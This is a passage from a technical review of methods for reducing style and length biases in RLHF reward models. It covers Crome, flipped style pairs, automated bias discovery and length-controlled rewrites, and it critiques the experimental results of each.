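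Srivastava and colleagues do not report results on RM-Bench. Its Normal split, where both answers have the same style, would have helped distinguish better judgment of content from weaker style bias.

### Effects on chatbots

In a best-of-N test, Gemma-2-9b-it generated candidate answers to all 2,985 RewardBench prompts, and GPT-4 compared the answers that different reward models chose. With four candidates per prompt, GPT-4 judged Crome's choice better 28% of the time, the ordinary reward model's choice better 14% of the time, and the rest ties. With 32 candidates, Crome won 45% of the comparisons and the ordinary model won 22%. Crome's results against RRM were almost identical. GPT-4 had instructions to judge mainly on content rather than style, which is also the aim of Crome's training.

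Safety improved less than one might expect from the RewardBench scores. On WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless requests, about 32% of attacks succeeded with each reward model when it chose between two candidate answers. With 32 candidates, the rate rose to 42.1% for the ordinary model, 41.7% for RRM and 39.4% for Crome.

The researchers then trained Gemma with three rounds of DPO and tested it on AlpacaEval.

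| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 52.4 | 77.7 | 3,572 |
| RRM | 56.2 | 79.6 | 3,774 |
| Crome | 59.9 | 78.5 | 3,445 |

The chatbot trained with Crome had the best length-controlled result, but its answers were only 4% shorter than those of the chatbot trained with the ordinary reward model. RRM made answers longer in this comparison but shortened them by more than a quarter in the original RRM experiments. The two experiments used different preference data and DPO procedures, so neither result shows how RRM affects length in general.

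### A theorem about ideal edits

The June 2025 version includes a theorem on why editing only content should help. Suppose a reward model scores answers by r = aC + bS, where the content attribute C and the style attribute S are each +1 or −1. If an edit changes C from −1 to +1 and leaves S alone, the score rises by 2a whatever b is, so the pair measures the effect of content alone.

Srivastava and colleagues extend this to k content attributes and ℓ style attributes under four assumptions:

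- The true reward depends only on single content attributes and products of two, and few of these terms matter.
- The learned reward can also include style attributes and their products with content.
- Each edit flips one content attribute and holds the others fixed.
- Style attributes are never effects of content attributes, so an edit to content leaves style unchanged.

The fitting procedure looks for coefficients that reproduce the reward differences across m edited pairs exactly, and among these it picks the set with the smallest sum of absolute values. With high probability, the error in the coefficients is then at most

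c · R · (4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ) / m)).

Here c is a constant and R is the total size of the true coefficients, excluding the largest ones, whose number is proportional to k. If R is zero, the procedure recovers the true reward exactly. The number of style attributes appears only inside a logarithm, so with five content attributes, going from 100 style attributes to 100,000 makes the second term in the brackets only 57% larger.

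The cancellation also removes all evidence about b, so a model with a very large bonus for bullet points would fit the edited pairs as well as one with none. The procedure sets b to zero only because it favors small coefficients. Crome's loss doesn't, and its training set still includes the original pairs, which do reward style. The theorem therefore doesn't show that Crome's training would remove an existing style bonus.

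The last assumption also conflicts with the rest of the paper. Srivastava and colleagues justify their tie pairs by arguing that style changes when a rewriter edits content, for example when an answer becomes longer as it becomes clearer. If an edit raises both C and S, the score rises by 2a + 2b, and the pair can't distinguish a reward for content from a reward for style. The theorem doesn't describe the pairs Crome trains on, though it might still describe an ideal that the tie pairs help to approximate. The ICLR version leaves the theorem out and lists formal guarantees as future work.

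That version tests for two side effects, changes in length and added flattery. Length differences within the edited pairs cluster more tightly around zero than those in the original data, and improving an answer didn't make it more flattering to the user. These checks make a systematic length bias less likely, but they don't cover layout, tone or the rewriter's own habits.

### How much comes from the rewriter

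Gemini 2.0 Flash is much more capable than the 9-billion-parameter model trained on its rewrites. Gemini identifies what matters for each question and adds facts to the improved answers. Crome's gains might therefore come mostly from distillation, the transfer of knowledge from a strong model to a weaker one, with little contribution from the causal design.

Srivastava and colleagues answer this by having both of their rewriters, Gemini and the weaker Gemma-3-27B-IT, judge RewardBench directly.

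| Rewriter | Its own accuracy as a judge (%) | Accuracy of the Crome model (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.96 | 87.84 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 82.96 | 85.15 |

Both Crome models beat their rewriters, so they can't simply be copying the rewriters' verdicts. The way their training pairs are labelled may explain the improvement. A judge has to work out which of two answers is worse and may miss the error, but when a rewriter is told to make an answer less accurate, the instruction determines the label.

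However, the comparison overstates Crome's advantage. About a third of its lead over Gemini comes from the Chat section, where the ordinary reward model already beat Gemini without rewrites. The researchers also asked the rewriters for verdicts without giving them the attributes or step-by-step instructions they had when rewriting. And distillation doesn't require copying verdicts, since an improved answer that explains why dark surfaces absorb more heat passes on that knowledge in its text.

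Crome still beat RRM with the weaker rewriter, so the method doesn't depend on Gemini. But the Crome model's accuracy fell by 2.7 points with that rewriter, which was itself 2.0 points less accurate, and a fall of that kind would be expected from distillation. In a sample of 50 questions, the two rewriters agreed on about 3.6 out of five attributes, so the drop probably came more from how well they rewrote the answers than from which attributes they chose.

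Gemma-3-27B-IT is also newer than Gemma-2-9b-it, the model it helped train, and three times its size. A clearer test would have Gemma-2-9b-it rewrite its own training data, so that any improvement couldn't come from a stronger model's knowledge.

Two other experiments narrow down why Crome outperforms RRM. Giving RRM 50% more data left its average at about 82.5%, while Crome with a third less data still reached 85.95%, so the size of the training set isn't responsible. But the extra data contained nothing from Gemini, and relabeling the original pairs with Gemini would have been a closer control. The second experiment replaced the five quality attributes with emoji, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice, and accuracy fell substantially. Text from a strong rewriter is evidently not enough. Still, if the version with more emoji counted as the improved one, the model learned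 a style bias from those pairs, and lower accuracy was to be expected.

The large gain in Safety remains hard to explain. The researchers suggest that improved answers refuse dangerous requests more often. They measured refusal rates of 21.3% for improved answers and 17.2% for the original chosen ones, but the standard deviations were 13.3 and 9.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

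### Smaller errors, 2026

An answer in which greenhouse gases brighten the sky is easy to reject. Work in 2026 used smaller errors and controlled them more strictly, often by not using a language model.

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for image captions on pairs made by changing a single fact in a correct caption, such as turning a red fence blue. A simple program made 22,000 pairs in ten seconds. Because only one fact changes, both captions in a pair have the same author and style. For comparison, they trained a model to prefer human captions to a language model's captions of the same images. It scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing gives about 50%, so differences in authorship can evidently push a reward model below chance as well as weaken the training signal.

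They also tried captions borrowed from other images, the equivalent of RRM's mismatched prompts. The model learned to reject 99% of these in training but did worse on the benchmark than the untrained model. It could succeed in training by checking whether a caption's topic matched the image, without learning to tell accurate from inaccurate captions of the same image.

The choice of errors matters too. Li and colleagues ranked their edits by how strongly each one affected CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption matches an image. They trained one reward model on the edits with the strongest effect and another on those with the weakest. The two scored almost the same on the main benchmark, at 59.7% and 60.3%, but one scored 72.0% at detecting invented details and 63.4% on reasoning, while the other scored 78.4% and 56.8%. Crome's choice of five attributes per question could likewise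 affect what its reward model detects without changing its average score much.

Planted errors may also differ from those chatbots make. Li and colleagues trained another model on 3,462 pairs of correct and incorrect outputs from the captioning models themselves. Using it to choose among 16 captions lowered the share that mentioned an absent object by 5.1 points, while models trained on planted errors brought no improvement. But it scored 61.5% on a benchmark where a planted-error model of the same size scored 66.9%. In these experiments, they trained a single linear layer on top of a frozen model, so the results may not carry over to text reward models trained in full.

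*StructReward* (2026) has a strong language model rewrite one step of a correct worked solution. A program then discards the result unless exactly one step has changed, which is a stricter check than asking a language model whether anything else changed. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) applies the same idea to records of AI agents at work, making small edits to the text of a high-scoring record but leaving the tool calls and their outputs unchanged.

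*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) creates wrong steps by moving later steps from the same solution too early. It avoids rewriting on the grounds that synthetic errors can carry superficial artifacts. The moved steps may be true and are usually relevant, but they don't yet follow from the steps before them. This increased the training data from about 26,000 pairs to 220,000. Like RRM, the method puts existing text in the wrong place, but the text stays on topic, so a model can't reject it for irrelevance alone.

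When a language model writes both versions, developers can test whether style predicts the label. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) trains simple classifiers on style features alone to test whether they can separate its good responses from its bad ones. It also paraphrases every response and checks whether reward models keep the same preferences. Running the style classifiers on Crome's edited pairs would show how often a reward model could predict the label from style alone.

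## Choosing which style attributes to vary, 2025 to 2026

A developer who makes style-swapped or flipped pairs has to decide which styles to vary. Some style preferences are reasonable. Most readers, for example, would rather have ten instructions as a numbered list than as a paragraph. If a reward model scores lists higher about as often as people prefer them, pairs that train it to stop doing so will make it worse. The developer therefore needs to measure how often people prefer each style and how often the reward model scores it higher.

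Bharadwaj and colleagues took both measurements for five features. They released the work in June 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

### Comparing reward models with people

The features are length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). For example, "hemodynamic homeostasis" in the jargon version of an answer about the benefits of exercise replaces the plain version's mention of healthy blood pressure.

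The researchers collected 100 queries per feature. For length, structure and jargon, they took one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers. Testing for sycophancy requires a user with an opinion, so they generated loaded questions, such as one suggesting that modern art is lazy. For vagueness, they used research questions about language processing. GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote its answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. As in RATE, the test compares the two rewrites.

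Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid online workers judged the pairs for four of the features. Judging vagueness required expert knowledge, so three of the paper's authors judged those pairs, which makes those judgments less independent. After the researchers dropped ties and three-way splits, 85 to 98 pairs remained per feature.

For pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the reward model scores the version with the feature higher and 0 otherwise. Let hᵢ be 1 if most of the people preferred that version and 0 otherwise. Over N pairs,

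skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ and miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|.

Skew is how often the model picks the version with the feature. It should match the human rate, (1/N) Σ hᵢ, which need not be 50%. Miscalibration is how often the model disagrees with the human majority. A model can match the human rate and still disagree with people on every pair, for instance if people pick the version with a list in half of the pairs and the model picks it only in the other half.

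Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, but 12.6% for structure. The models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. They chose the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. A developer who looked for skew above 50% would therefore have corrected lists instead of jargon, even though the models differed from people far more on jargon.

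For each feature, the researchers also measured the correlation between how much more of it one response had and whether that response was chosen. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people, a mild dislike, and +0.36 for reward models, a clear preference. Lists were an exception to this pattern.

The results for jargon show why the controlled pairs were necessary. In the Skywork training data, the response with jargon won slightly more often than the one without it. In the controlled pairs, most people preferred the plain version. Jargon may win in ordinary data because knowledgeable answers tend to contain it, and a reward model trained on that data could easily learn to reward the jargon instead of the knowledge. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that such differences may also arise because people notice a feature more easily when it is isolated. The two sets of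 judgments also came from different people.

Results for language models acting as judges don't carry over to reward models. The reward models chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, but three judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose them about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Pairs that penalise sycophancy might therefore improve the judges but make the reward models worse.

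### When a style preference is legitimate

Zhang and colleagues set the target at 50% instead of the human rate, so they counted a model as unbiased if it chose the formatted response in half of otherwise identical pairs. The table shows how often four models chose the formatted response. FsfairX is the open reward model that Park and colleagues merged with their own.

| Preference model | Bold type | List | Emoji |
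| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 |
| Park and colleagues' merged model | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 |

By the 50% standard, a reward model that matched the people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study would count as badly biased towards lists. Zhang and colleagues accept that some format preferences may be intrinsic to people, but they object that chatbot training amplifies such preferences, so even one that people share can become excessive. Someone who picks the list in nine comparisons out of ten doesn't necessarily want every answer to be a list.

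Both positions are reasonable, because a preference can be right on some prompts and wrong on others. Lists probably suit one-sentence factual questions unusually well, so how often people prefer lists on those questions is weak evidence about requests for a story or for comfort. The ideal reward model would favour lists where people want them, and a single rate can't show whether a model does this.

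A correction can also look successful on average while failing on particular prompts. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-tested a published method that estimates the effect of length on scores and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval answers, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But when the researchers compared answers to the same prompt after the correction, the four strongest models favoured shorter answers. On school maths problems, all five favoured longer ones.

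For sycophancy, the rate at which people choose the flattering answer may be the wrong target for a reward model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies a bias in human labelling and proves that it predicts when a learned reward will favour agreement over correctness. If people choose the flattering answer half the time, a developer who cares about honesty may want the reward model to choose it less often. Miscalibration against the human rate would then rise as the model improved, so the developer would need another measure of success, such as accuracy on questions with a false premise.

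### Flipped pairs and overcorrection

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. In the leap-year example, the chosen answer might correctly mention the seasons while the rejected answer wrongly blames the Moon. GPT-4o would put the answer about the Moon into bullets, and that answer would still be labeled as rejected.

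These are flipped pairs because the rejected response always has the over-rewarded style. They don't hold content fixed, since the two responses were different answers to begin with. An advantage of this is that the label is usually true, because the rejected answer was already worse and adding bullets doesn't correct its content.

A reward model can often rank a style-swapped pair correctly from content alone, in which case the pair has little effect on the model's style preference. If the chosen answer leads by three points, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of about 0.05. If a bonus for bullets cuts that lead to one point, the magnitude rises to 0.27. The pairs therefore affect training mainly where the style bonus is large compared with the difference in content.

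Some of the labels may be wrong. If a user asks for a list and neither response provides one, reformatting the rejected response as a list may make it the better of the two. During labelling, GPT-4o judges whether the query calls for a list, but the paper's selection rule depends only on the two responses.

Unlike the other attributes, vagueness isn't purely a matter of style. GPT-4o was instructed to mention many aspects of the topic without much detail on any, which removes information. The vagueness pairs are closer to content-degrading pairs, and they produced the largest improvement.

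The researchers made between 500 and 1,000 pairs per feature and trained each of the four reward models further on them. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in 250 ordinary examples. The table shows average results, with changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Models' rate before | Human rate | Change in models' rate | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
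| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | −29.8 | −22.8 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −25.8 | −17.1 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | below the human rate | about 50% | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. But miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. The models already chose lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often, so making them choose either less often moved them away from people's preferences.

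This effect was almost inevitable, because nothing in the pairs depends on the human rate. The feature always appears in the rejected response, so a larger penalty on it always lowers the training loss, as with rewrites that are always rejected. Only the amount of training and the ordinary data in the mixture limit how large the penalty grows.

Only the changes in vagueness and jargon have intervals that exclude zero, so the increases for structure and sycophancy and the small improvement for length could be due to chance. The intervals are probably too wide, because they treat the results before and after training as separate samples, even though both used the same queries. All five rates did move in the direction the overcorrection account predicts.

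### What the training changed

For length, the models' rate fell by 15 points towards the human rate, but they disagreed with people only 3.4 points less often. One reason is that the people barely agreed with one another. The paper's measure of agreement counts a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. Three people voting by coin toss would average 75%, because a quarter of their votes would be unanimous. The human judges averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. They could also vote for a tie, which somewhat lowers the average expected from chance, but their majority votes on these two attributes evidently contain a lot of noise. Agreement was higher for structure (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%).

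A model can't learn to predict votes that are close to random, however good its training data. The overall human rate is more reliable than the individual votes, because random errors partly cancel when averaged over 90 pairs.

The training seems to have mostly made the models choose these features less often, without teaching them when the features help. The change in rate alone could account for almost all of the drop in disagreement with people. If a model picks the version with the feature at rate s, people pick it at rate h, and the two choices are independent, they will disagree on a fraction s(1 − h) + h(1 − s) of the pairs. For jargon, this gives a fall of 15 points, from 48.5% before training to 33.5% after, and the observed fall was 17.1 points. For length, it gives a fall of 5 points, and the observed fall was 3.4.

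By the same formula, the original models disagreed with people about jargon on more than half of the pairs, which is no better than choosing at random with the same overall rate.

The weak result on length may also have a technical cause. The researchers limited training texts to 512 tokens, which may have cut the extra text from some of the lengthened responses.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also pooled 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness and trained on all three sets together. Skew for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, and for jargon from 47.5% to just over 23%. Miscalibration fell by 3.6 points for length, 15.1 for jargon and 17.9 for vagueness, while the RewardBench score dropped by about 0.9%. These gains are close to the single-feature results, with half as many pairs for length and vagueness and two-thirds as many for jargon. The reported figures don't cover structure or sycophancy.

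### How many pairs to add

A few hundred pairs can be enough to overshoot. Zhang and colleagues had shown that biased pairs making up 0.7% of the training data could create a strong preference for lists or bold type. They also tried other amounts, with these results:

| Share of biased pairs | Chose the list (%) | Chose bold type (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.0 | 57.5 |
| 0.14% | 71.5 | 61.0 |
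| 0.35% | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| 0.70% | 77.5 | 88.0 |
| 1.40% | 79.5 | not reported |

About 100 list pairs, or 0.14% of the 71,600 pairs Zhang and colleagues started from, were enough to produce most of the preference for lists. Using ten times as many raised it by only eight more points. The preference for bold type changed little at first, then jumped as they added more pairs. The biases also interacted. When the researchers added equal numbers of list and bold pairs, the preference for bold tended to dominate, so they used twice as many list pairs.

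A developer therefore can't choose the number of corrective pairs in advance. Adding them in small batches and measuring skew after each batch would be safer than adding a thousand at once. Removing an established preference may take more pairs than creating a new one, since the ordinary data continue to reinforce the established preference.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the biases in chatbots trained with the reward models. They trained some with ordinary DPO, in which the reward model labels a fixed set of answers, and others with methods in which the chatbot keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score. With repeated rounds of DPO, the chatbot was about as biased after 20,000 training examples as the ordinary version was after 60,000, and it became more biased in later rounds. A chatbot trained with the reward model whose own training data contained no lists or bold type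 still came to use more of both.

Zhang and colleagues tried deleting biased data instead of adding corrective pairs. Removing every pair with bold type or a list discarded 57% of their data, and accuracy on the Chat Hard section of RewardBench fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. They had better results from a reward model with one output for quality and another for format, trained so that the quality score did not rise with the number of bold words or list items. Its preference for bold fell from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss on RewardBench. That method needs a rule for counting the feature, which is easy to write for bold type but hard for vagueness.

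### Finding attributes automatically

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features from known problems, so they could have missed others. Fein and colleagues, for example, found that strong reward models still favour overconfident answers. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose and refine possible biases. They found that a leading open reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, often favours redundant spacing and made-up content. Few developers would have thought to test for the spacing. At OpenAI, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to turn a reward model into a readable list of criteria. The list could also suggest features to test.

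*RewardExplainer*, from September 2026, also retrains the reward model. The researchers train a language model, the explainer, to read two responses and describe the behaviour that made one score higher. A description passes if adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response raises its score and removing it from the higher-scoring one lowers that score. For one reward model, 48% of the best explainer's descriptions passed, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, about 25% would pass, so a single pass is only moderate evidence that a description is correct.

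A description can pass the test even when the reward model is right to reward what it describes. For a prompt in the paper about why cattle can fly, adding a plain statement that they can't to a confused answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. A good reward model should reward that correction. The researchers therefore keep a description as a possible bias only if the reward model's preference for that pair also differed from the human choice. GPT-5.5 then groups and filters the remaining descriptions.

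From 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, this produced six biases:

- padding that repeats the answer
- polished or prestigious wording
- repeating the user's own context
- adding neighbouring topics
- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

The last item shows a weakness of the filter. In the paper's example, the answer gains an invented confidence range of 80 to 90%, which is clearly bad. But a well-founded range is useful, and when a pair contains one, a model can disagree with people about that pair for an unrelated reason. The researchers did not ask people to compare answers with and without each behaviour, so they had no human preference rate to use as a target.

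They built the training pairs in much the same way as Bharadwaj and colleagues, by adding each behaviour to rejected responses. They kept a pair only if GPT-4o judged that the chosen response was still better and that only the rejected one had the behaviour. This left 528 to 811 pairs per reward model, which they mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs. As a control, they trained the same reward models on the same total number of ordinary pairs.

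The table gives accuracy (%) before training, after training on ordinary pairs only, and after training on the mixture. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench tests general ability.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FsfairX, 8B | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
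| RM-Mistral, 7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2, 1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

The control shows that ordinary pairs alone account for 60 to 71% of the gains on RewardHackBench. In that benchmark's style category, the targeted pairs did no better than ordinary ones for any of the three models. They had a clearer advantage on JudgeBiasBench, where they added four to five points for the two older models, but the newer Skywork model gained almost nothing from them. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not include such a control, though extra ordinary data would be unlikely to lower skew for jargon by 26 points.

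*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, from July 2025, introduced REFORM, which uses no descriptions. A language model trained to write good answers builds a response one token at a time, choosing from its most likely next tokens one that keeps the reward model's score low. The result should be a good answer that the reward model underrates. A second language model, trained on reversed preferences, writes bad answers the same way, but chooses tokens that keep the score high.

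The researchers did this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently. They kept only the new responses that the model ranked wrongly against the other response in the pair, and added them with the corrected label. This increased the training data by about 10%, while RRM needed eight times the original data in the same experiments. The generated response is preferred in some pairs and rejected in others, which should reduce leakage.

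On average, the retrained models resisted four kinds of altered text better than ordinary reward models and RRM did: padded text, and text with harmful words capitalised, repeated or misspelled. They did slightly worse only on capitalisation. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, but with 512 test pairs each, these differences could be due to chance.

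REFORM can find unnamed failures, but its developers acknowledge that it doesn't find the reasons for them. Without identifying an attribute, a team can't ask people how often they prefer it, and so can't tell when a correction has gone too far. The labels also depend on the two language models writing good and bad answers as intended. The researchers checked a sample with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, and suggest collecting human judgments as well.

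### A procedure, and why it ends with a retest

Together, these studies support a four-step procedure for a developer with a list of candidate attributes:

1. Make pairs that differ in one attribute, on the kinds of prompt the reward model will meet, and ask people which version they prefer.
2. Score the same pairs with the reward model.
3. Build training pairs only for attributes where the two rates clearly differ, and only in the direction that closes the gap.
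4. Measure all the attributes again, including those left alone.

Based on Bharadwaj and colleagues' figures, the developer would correct vagueness, jargon and length, leave structure alone, and treat sycophancy as a policy question. If each correction had its measured effect and no side effects, average miscalibration would fall by 8.7 points instead of 6.9. The first step needs more data than Bharadwaj and colleagues collected, because a rate measured on 100 pairs has a margin of error of up to ten points either way, and halving that margin takes about 400 pairs.

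The fourth step matters because corrections can have side effects. Park and colleagues' merged model had a weaker preference for bold type than FsfairX, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. Their training pairs targeted neither format, and the merging may have contributed.

A correction can also reverse a bias while leaving the overall score unchanged. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested a correction that estimates the effect of length by regression and subtracts it. On RM-Bench, it raised FsfairX's accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% on the Hard split but lowered it from 88.4% to 59.6% on the Easy split, leaving the average at 71.3%.

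Lamparth and colleagues give the clearest example of one bias replacing another. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama chatbot with a Skywork reward model, and subtracted up to eight points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same throughout, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the damage. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher.

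The experiment used a length penalty rather than constructed pairs, but pairs that train a reward model against length could have the same effect on a chatbot. They could also affect sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 chatbot responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in their reinforcement-learning experiment.

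They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a real correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, because the outcome depends on which answers the chatbot learns to write. This applies to skew, miscalibration and RewardBench accuracy. They recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N sampling or a short run of reinforcement learning, with at least two chatbots, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy in the answers. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none was reported with enough information to rule out that the bias had moved elsewhere.

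## Separating length from content, 2025 to 2026

Length is the easiest style attribute to control, because a program can count the words in a response. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to make one set of pairs that varies length and another that varies content, and trained reward models on both. They posted the work in November 2025 and presented it at AAAI, an AI conference, in 2026. Another group changed the prompts instead of the responses.

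### Two sets of rewrites

Kim and colleagues started with a public collection of 699,000 preference pairs. They sorted the responses into five length bins, from very short (up to 41 tokens) to very long (over 377), and looked for pairs whose preferred response was one to three bins longer than the other. They found 225,358 and drew 50,000 at random.

To vary length, GPT-4o-mini produced about 474,000 rewrites that matched a response's length to that of the other response in its pair. It did this by adding or cutting filler, repeating or removing sentences, paraphrasing, or changing the format. To vary content, it produced about 471,000 more rewrites that stayed within the same length bin but swapped facts, removed details, added examples, or turned figurative language into plain statements. A classifier that compared meanings then discarded less than 1% of the total.

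One original response describes a singer's fourth studio album and says he has been active since the 1970s. A rewrite of the same length changes this to his fifth album and the 1980s. In training, the reward model should learn to score the original higher than this rewrite.

But changing the content doesn't always make a response worse. Another rewrite of that response names two of the singer's hits and matches both to the right albums, which is arguably an improvement. The method still treats the original as better, because the classifier checks only whether the meaning has changed, not whether the response is worse.

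### Reversals as a sign of bias

To find the pairs affected by length bias, Kim and colleagues set aside the original labels and scored the responses with a reference reward model. When the model preferred a long response to a short one, they shortened the long response to the length of the short one and compared the two again. They also compared the original long response with a version of the short one lengthened to match it. If the model's choice reversed in more than half of these comparisons, they counted the pair as length-biased.

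By this test, 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.43%) were length-biased. For most pairs, almost all or almost none of the comparisons reversed the choice, so a somewhat different threshold would have given a similar figure.

Kim and colleagues then turned the reversed comparisons into training pairs, labelled with the model's new choice. If the long response won at first but lost after shortening, the short response is labelled as better than the shortened version of the long one. This produced 198,778 pairs. They added 213,699 pairs in which an original response is preferred to its same-length rewrite, and had 412,286 pairs after removing duplicates.

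A reversal doesn't prove that the model was biased, because shortening can also remove something that matters. The same three scores fit both explanations:

| Explanation | Long response | Short response | Long response after shortening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model rewards length | 1.0 for content + 1.0 for length = 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Shortening removed a good point | 2.0 for content | 1.5 | 1.0 |

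In the second row, the model has no length bias and was right both times. The new training label is also right, since the shortened response is worse than the short one. But Kim and colleagues wrongly infer that the original long response was worse too. Pairs like this inflate the 47.43% figure.

A response that drops three length bins goes from over 377 tokens to at most 98, losing at least 74% of its text. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) divide a response's win rate into two parts: desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and doesn't depend on length, and the amount of information, which does. If a longer response wins because it has more information, cutting it to a quarter of its length will probably make it lose for a good reason, and such losses may be common.

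A different problem arises if the shortened response keeps all its content. The annotator's label favoured the longer response in every sampled pair. If the reference model also prefers that response at first, but prefers the other one after the lengths are equalised, the new label overrides the annotator's. The only evidence for the change is the model's ranking of two responses of equal length, so any errors it makes about content become training labels.

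It is unclear how well the reference model judges content. Kim and colleagues identify it only as OpenLLaMA-3B, a name they also use for a base language model without any preference training. If the reference model's scoring layer was never trained on preferences, its choices would be weak evidence of quality, both before and after a change of length.

The rewriter's style could also cause reversals. Of the 11 rewrites the paper prints for the response about the singer, six contain the word "indeed", which is not in the original. A simple control would be to have GPT-4o-mini rewrite the long response without changing its length. If the preference still reversed, length would not be the reason.

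The training pairs are also vulnerable to rewriter leakage, because the rewritten response loses in most of them. It wins only when lengthening the short response caused the reversal.

### Reward models that score at chance

Kim and colleagues retrained an existing reward model built on OpenLLaMA-3B. The table shows its accuracy (%) averaged over three runs. The first row uses Chatbot Arena votes in which people preferred the response that was at least two length bins shorter.

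| Test | Before | After | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter response preferred | 24.9 | 49.3 | 50 |
| RewardBench: Chat | 71.8 | 49.1 | 50 |
| RewardBench: Chat Hard | 48.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| RewardBench: Safety | 33.4 | 52.9 | 50 |
| RewardBench: Reasoning | 42.0 | 49.5 | 50 |
| RewardBench: average | 48.6 | 50.6 | 50 |
| RewardBench 2: factuality | 36.4 | 46.1 | 25 |
| RewardBench 2: average without Ties | 29.3 | 27.6 | 25 |

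In the first row, the shorter response is always correct, so accuracy is how often the model picks the shorter response. Before retraining, the model picked the longer response three times out of four, and afterwards it picked each about equally often. This is good evidence that retraining removed most of a strong length preference.

There is much less evidence that the model judges content instead of length. Its accuracy on all four RewardBench sections moved to about 50%, which is what guessing would give, though Kim and colleagues describe this as more balanced performance. The old length preference had probably helped on Chat and hurt on Safety, where the right answer is often a short refusal, and both effects disappeared along with the preference.

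The last row also shows a small decline, although the paper reports an improvement. The paper gives the original model's average as 25.0%, but the five scores it lists for that model average 29.3%. Only factuality clearly improved, rising almost ten points to a score well above guessing. The model was trained on responses with swapped facts, so it may have learned something about accuracy.

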